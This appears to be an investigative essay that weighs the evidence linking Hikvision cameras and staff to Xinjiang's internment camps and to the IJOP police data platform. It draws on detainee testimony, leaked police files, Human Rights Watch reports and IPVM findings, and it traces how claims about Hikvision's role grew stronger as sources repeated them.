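The House of Commons committee that recommended a ban on Hikvision in July 2021 stated that the company's cameras "provide the primary camera technology used in the internment camps". Hikvision called this "unsubstantiated and not underpinned by evidence" in the letter to its British partners that IPVM quotes. The word "primary" was indeed hard to support, because probably nobody outside the Chinese authorities knows which manufacturer supplied most of the camps. But Fraser Sampson noticed that the letter didn't make clear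 whether Hikvision denied having any cameras in the camps. He asked the company and got no answer. When Guan's video came out a few months later, Hikvision declined to comment on IPVM's findings.

Chinese authorities targeted Guan, who made the video. In early 2022, state security officers questioned his relatives in Henan and held his father for questioning from noon until nine in the evening, according to Lu, who interviewed Guan and his mother.

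### Ovalbek Turdakun's account

Ovalbek Turdakun, a Christian from China's Kyrgyz minority, has described how guards used cameras in the cells of a camp where he spent ten months of 2018. He arrived in the United States in April 2022.

Turdakun shared a cell with about two dozen men. He told TechCrunch that the cameras were "always on and watching", in an interview retold in Mezha.Media's *The former prisoner of Xinjiang describes life in Chinese detention camps* (2022). If anyone spoke, a voice from a loudspeaker told him to stop. Detainees had to raise a hand to the camera for permission to use the toilet, and the guards ordered them to stay seated. The door often stayed shut for long periods, and food came through a slot. The China Project quotes Turdakun calling the cameras "virtual guards". According to a book on the camps that Healy cites, one to three guards could manage an entire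 floor with cameras.

His identification of Hikvision is the weaker part of the account. In a video interview, Healy showed Turdakun the company's logo, and he immediately recognised it as the one on the cameras in his cell and around his city. Healy could have tested this better by showing him several logos, or by asking him to describe the cameras before he saw any logo. After his release in November 2018, and before the family went to Kyrgyzstan, Turdakun also lived among street cameras that he says were Hikvision's, so he could have mistakenly remembered seeing their logo in his cell.

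The people around him also had an interest in the answer. Healy had travelled to Kyrgyzstan in December 2021 to help the family with their immigration papers, when they feared deportation to China. Chris Smith, a US congressman, supported their case with a letter saying that Turdakun could give vital evidence about the use of technology from companies "such as Hikvision". These interests are a reason to look for corroboration, but not to think that he made it up. He had ten months to look at the cameras, and a Hikvision camera in a Chinese cell would not be surprising.

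Other evidence supports Turdakun's account of the conditions. TechCrunch could not verify the account independently, but a sketch he drew of the camp matched satellite images of the site. Amnesty International's *Night duty* quotes other former detainees who describe cell cameras, constant noise from a loudspeaker and lights that never went out, but don't say who made the cameras. One had to sleep with his face uncovered and turned towards the camera, and two cellmates on watch would wake him if he moved out of position.

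Turdakun's testimony is reasonable evidence that one camp had Hikvision cameras in its cells. It doesn't establish who sold or installed them, and Mezha.Media doesn't name the camp, so its report can't be used to check his account against the tenders. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied his allegations in general terms. Hikvision said through a public relations firm that it "takes all reports regarding human rights very seriously". Neither reply, as reported by Mezha.Media, disputed any specific detail.

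### The Karakax List and the Xinjiang Police Files

Unlike the tenders, the leaked records that Zenz has studied describe the people in the camps. One of these records, the Karakax List, is an internal table from Moyu that he analysed in 2020. It contains case notes on 311 residents whom the authorities had detained, most of them in 2017 and 2018. The recorded reasons for detention include praying, wearing a veil, applying for a passport and having too many children. Local officials added their opinions on whom to release. Dooley had reported in 2018 that one-fifth of the adults from one Moyu village were in the camps.

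These findings show that a "re-education centre" in Moyu was a place where the county locked people up for ordinary religious and family life. Hikvision had agreed to supply monitoring equipment for such a centre, and it held the contract while this was happening. Because the list is a register of people, it does not show whether Hikvision's equipment arrived or how much the company knew about the detainees. Chinese officials called the list a fabrication.

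The Xinjiang Police Files, released in May 2022, came from police computers in two other counties, Shufu and Tekes. They contain photographs of more than 2,800 detainees, speeches by senior officials and instructions to guards, including an order to shoot people who tried to escape. The files are very strong evidence that the camps were in effect prisons. The Chinese foreign ministry dismissed the release as a smear.

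IPVM searched the files and found evidence of Hikvision cameras in police cases from Shufu in 2018, with some cameras identifiable by serial number, Axios reports. In one case, a Hikvision camera captured the number plate of a Uyghur man's car, and the police data system sent an alert for his "immediate arrest" to the nearest station because of his links abroad. In those years, such links could get a person sent to a camp.

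That camera monitored traffic, so it links Hikvision's equipment to how police found people to detain, not to the surveillance of people in custody. Shufu is also not one of the counties where Hikvision had a contract. Neither Hikvision nor the Chinese embassy responded when Axios asked about the findings.

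## Hikvision's link to the Integrated Joint Operations Platform

According to IPVM, the police data system that sent the alert in Shufu was the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). Xinjiang's police use it to combine data on residents and pick out people for questioning or detention. Companies belonging to CETC, the defence contractor that controls Hikvision, built the platform. Some of Hikvision's critics say that Hikvision helped build it. The evidence for that is thin, but there is good evidence that Hikvision cameras fed data into the system.

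### How the system works

Much of what outsiders know about the IJOP comes from Human Rights Watch, a campaign group based in New York. Its February 2018 news release, *China*, describes the system using police procurement notices, which began in August 2016, official media and interviews, some with people who had seen the system on a screen. Kashgar prefecture, which includes Shufu, seems to have been one of the first places to use the system regularly.

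The IJOP's data come from:

- cameras, some with face recognition or night vision, at places such as schools, supermarkets and the homes of religious figures
- checkpoints that record number plates and identity cards
- "wifi sniffers", devices that pick up the unique addresses of nearby phones and computers
- officials who visit people at home and enter what they learn
- existing records on health, banking, family planning and vehicle ownership

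An Urumqi businessman showed Human Rights Watch a form he had to fill in for the system in 2017. It asked how many times a day he prayed and whether he had travelled to any of 26 "sensitive" countries.

Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) is much more detailed, because by then the group had a copy of the phone app that officers use to communicate with the IJOP. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse engineered the app, studying its code and data to see what it does. Human Rights Watch could then recreate some of the app's screens and read the code behind others. Someone who knew the app recognised the screenshots.

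The code listed 36 types of people for special attention. They included people who had stopped using a smartphone, seldom used their front door, had collected money for mosques "with enthusiasm", or had links to someone abroad. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp. Most of the criteria did not mention religion or ethnicity, and the system appears to collect data on everyone in Xinjiang.

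Much of the platform's logic seems to consist of simple if-then rules. If the person buying petrol for a car is not its registered owner, an officer has to find out why. If a household uses an unusual amount of electricity, an officer visits and chooses an explanation from a menu, such as new appliances or renovation. The officer then records whether the police should investigate further.

At some checkpoints the system also compares people's faces, identity cards or phones with its records. When it finds a match, it can send officers instructions to collect information from the person, hold them for interrogation or arrest them immediately. A man whom Human Rights Watch calls Alim set off an alarm as he entered a shopping mall, about a week after his release from a detention centre. The police advised him to stay away from public places.

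Officials had to follow up an alert the same day, but it did not automatically send anyone to a camp because they also considered other things, such as how the person behaved in political study meetings. But two people told Human Rights Watch that they had seen the system produce lists of people for the police to round up. Two reports by local work teams repeated the instruction that those "who ought to be taken, should be taken".

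Human Rights Watch had no password for the app, so it never logged in or connected to the IJOP's servers, and it studied only one version, from November 2017. It could see what officers had to ask and which categories existed, but not how the central software chose people, how many alerts it sent or how often an arrest followed. Human Rights Watch calls the central system "largely a black box". The app also did not show who made the cameras that supplied the data.

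### The CETC companies that built it

According to procurement notices, the supplier of the IJOP is Xinjiang Lianhai Cangzhi, a wholly owned subsidiary of CETC. (Human Rights Watch uses this spelling; the Chinese characters are normally romanized as "Chuangzhi".) In March 2016, CETC announced a government contract for a big data program that would flag unusual behaviour to predict terrorism.

Hebei Far East Communication System Engineering made the platform's app. Human Rights Watch found the company's copyright line in the code and matched the app's digital certificate to that of another app the company had officially released. China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) owned all of Hebei Far East until 2017 and kept nearly 40 percent when it sold the rest. CETC also makes the "data doors" at some checkpoints, which secretly read identifying numbers from people's phones as they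 walk through. In 2017 it set up a big data laboratory in Urumqi with the police.

This is strong evidence against CETC, and it makes Hikvision a sister company of the firms that built the IJOP, but it doesn't show that Hikvision did any of the work. CETC has many subsidiaries, and the documents identify two of them as the suppliers of the system and its app. As their common owner, CETC could have steered camera orders to Hikvision or made technical cooperation easier, but that possibility is only a reason to look for evidence of Hikvision's involvement.

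Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression* originally stated that the IJOP app used face recognition from Face++, a well-known Chinese supplier. The current web version explains that the Face++ code in the app does not work, and that the company says it has no relationship to the IJOP. The code misled careful researchers about the company's role, and a shared owner is weaker evidence of involvement than code inside the app.

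### The claim that Hikvision helped build it

Healy writes in his 2022 white paper that Human Rights Watch reported that Hikvision had won a contract "for the construction of IJOP". Human Rights Watch did not report this. Its 2018 release doesn't mention Hikvision. The full 2019 report names the company in its recommendations to businesses operating in Xinjiang and in one footnote, which states that follow-up research by Human Rights Watch shows that Hikvision "won a contract in 2017 to supply equipment to the IJOP".

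Supplying equipment is much less than building the system, and could mean only delivering cameras. Human Rights Watch also sent its questions about the IJOP to CETC and Hebei Far East but not to Hikvision, which would be odd if it believed Hikvision had built the system.

The footnote cites only Charles Rollet's *Foreign Policy* article of 13 June 2018, which Healy also links to and which is the earliest source for the claim. The footnote's wording suggests that Human Rights Watch did the research and Rollet published it, but either way they report a single finding. The footnote does not give the buyer, place, price or type of equipment. The contract might be one of the five police contracts, since Hikvision also won those in 2017.

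The claim then became stronger in IPVM's own coverage. Rollet also wrote for IPVM, and a note in International Campaign for Tibet's *Developing technological totalitarianism in Tibet* lists an October 2018 article of his whose title refers to evidence of Hikvision's "involvement" with the IJOP. The next month, IPVM's *Evidence of Dahua's Involvement In Xinjiang Surveillance* mentioned in passing that Hikvision "is helping build" the system. By 2022, IPVM was saying that Hikvision had a contract to build it, and cited Human Rights Watch.

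Setiwaldi (2023), in the UHRP briefing *Hikvision's Links to Human Rights Abuses in East Turkistan*, returned to the more modest claim that Hikvision won a contract to supply equipment, but added that the equipment included wifi sniffers. This may be correct, but the detail could also come from misreading the Human Rights Watch footnote, which is attached to a sentence about wifi sniffers.

Healy's one other piece of evidence, which does not depend on Human Rights Watch, is a 2018 job advertisement for a technician and project manager at Xinjiang Yuanjian Communication Technology, a company in Urumqi. The company wrote that it was cooperating with CETC and Hikvision on the "construction, implementation and operation and maintenance of the overall project". It also mentioned a 2016 demand by the regional party committee to build the IJOP faster in 60 pilot counties.

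Yuanjian's job advertisement is the best evidence that Hikvision did more for the IJOP than sell equipment. It named Hikvision alongside the IJOP's known builder, and its purpose was to recruit, not to make a point about human rights. Still, a small contractor has an obvious reason to mention large partners. The advertisement does not specify which company did what, and "cooperates" could describe a firm that installs Hikvision cameras it has bought.

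It is also unclear what "the overall project" was. Extending the IJOP to 60 counties would have required cameras, checkpoints, cabling and control rooms in each one, and a local contractor could reasonably describe installing all of these as building the IJOP. Hikvision may well have helped build the IJOP in this sense. The Urumqi contract, for example, included data centres and police checkpoints, which could have supplied the IJOP with data, although Healy cites no clause in any of the five contracts that required them to be connected to it. There is no evidence that Hikvision worked on the central software that flags people.

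### A number plate in Shufu

The leaked police records from Shufu are better evidence because they show a camera in use. Axios reports that after a Hikvision camera captured a Uyghur man's number plate, the police system automatically compared the number with a database, matched it to the driver's identity number, and then sent an alert for his "immediate arrest".

The camera gave the police the man's location, but the authorities decided that links abroad were grounds for arrest. One leaked directive ordered officials to question Uyghurs who had travelled abroad and to put in a camp anyone "for whom suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out". Axios does not report whether the police found the man or what happened to him.

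Hikvision almost certainly made the camera that identified the car. According to Setiwaldi, the Shufu report has an entry for the camera headed "Hikvision Device ID", which suggests that the police routinely handled data from Hikvision devices. A second report, by police in Kashgar, describes border authorities using a "Hikvision Device" to flag down a vehicle, supposedly on suspicion of terrorism.

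Axios identifies the system as the IJOP, but this is slightly less certain because Setiwaldi writes that both alerts went through an "anti-terrorism big data platform". Chinese police also run other data systems, including Police Cloud, and Human Rights Watch could not establish how Police Cloud was related to the IJOP.

The alerts very likely came from the IJOP, though, because their details fit it closely. The IJOP app had vehicle alerts that showed the number plate, the place and time, and what the officer should do. For a matched person, the listed actions could include immediate arrest, and people "linked to those abroad" were one of the system's 36 types. Human Rights Watch published these details three years before the police files came out, using a different source.

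The records do not show who sold or installed the Shufu camera, or who connected it to the police system. A local contractor could have done the work. But Hikvision almost certainly knew that police pooled this kind of data, since one of the 2017 police standards that list it as a co-author lets officers search image databases by personal characteristics. This general knowledge does not show that the company knew about this alert.

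### Command centres and the Urumqi institute

Healy's main evidence for a wider role is the tender in which officials wrote that most "stability maintenance" command centres used Hikvision's platform. But they may have meant only the centres in the Aksu region. In Healy's translation, the word "Xinjiang" before "County and City" is in square brackets, which means he added it, and the officials also wrote about Hikvision's "very large share" of video equipment in Aksu. Aksu has nine counties and cities, so "most" could mean as few as five.

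The buyer was the 45th Regiment of the Production and Construction Corps' 3rd Division. A Corps regiment is in practice a farming settlement. The 3rd Division's land is mainly in neighbouring Kashgar, so it is unclear why the officials were writing about Aksu. Healy infers from the order, which included 18 display screens, that the centre was for watching a local population of 2.7 million. That is roughly the population of all of Aksu, and far too many people for one regiment. He does not date the tender, but says IPVM discovered it just before publishing in May 2022.

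The platform the regiment wanted for its camera feeds was also a Hikvision product, the iMMS-8700, not the IJOP. If other command centres used the same product, Hikvision's software handled police video there, and the IJOP may have received some of its data that way. The passages Healy quotes don't mention a connection to the IJOP.

The evidence for a Hikvision research institute in Urumqi is stronger. IPVM's *Hikvision AI Training In Xinjiang Paramilitary Base, Now Denies* (2020) began with a map on Hikvision's Chinese website that showed a research centre in Xinjiang. More than a dozen notices advertised jobs at the armed police camp with a "Hangzhou Hikvision Xinjiang Research Institute", and IPVM matched photographs in them to satellite images of the site.

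Staff in these jobs labelled what images and videos showed so that recognition software could learn from them. Applicants needed only a junior high school education, and the pay was about 3,200 to 5,000 yuan a month (roughly $450 to $700). The notices said that applicants had to be Han because the camp had no halal food. Some asked for bilingual applicants, and IPVM speculates that the software needed knowledge of Uyghur. James Leibold, a scholar of Xinjiang, thought the work was "likely related" to Hikvision's surveillance systems. That is plausible, but the notices that IPVM quotes do not identify a customer or mention the IJOP.

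Hikvision denied that it had an institute or had approved the recruitment firm's notices. It also said it had corrected its website and had never hired the firm, Mai Bang Nuo. The company's remark about commercial customers seems to be a separate explanation for the regular Urumqi branch, whose own notices, such as the January 2020 one for the "safe city" engineer, had no Han-only rule. IPVM instead treats the remark as an admission that all the notices were Hikvision's.

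Hikvision's denial does not explain the map on its own website. A recruitment firm acting without permission would also have had to advertise jobs in Hikvision's name for more than two years without anyone at the company objecting. A month later, IPVM's *Hikvision Hides Xinjiang R&D Activities* reported that the map was gone and that Hikvision had deleted all of the dozens of job listings for its Urumqi office. Hikvision did not respond to IPVM's further questions. It probably did have people labelling images at the camp, whether or not it considered them a research institute.
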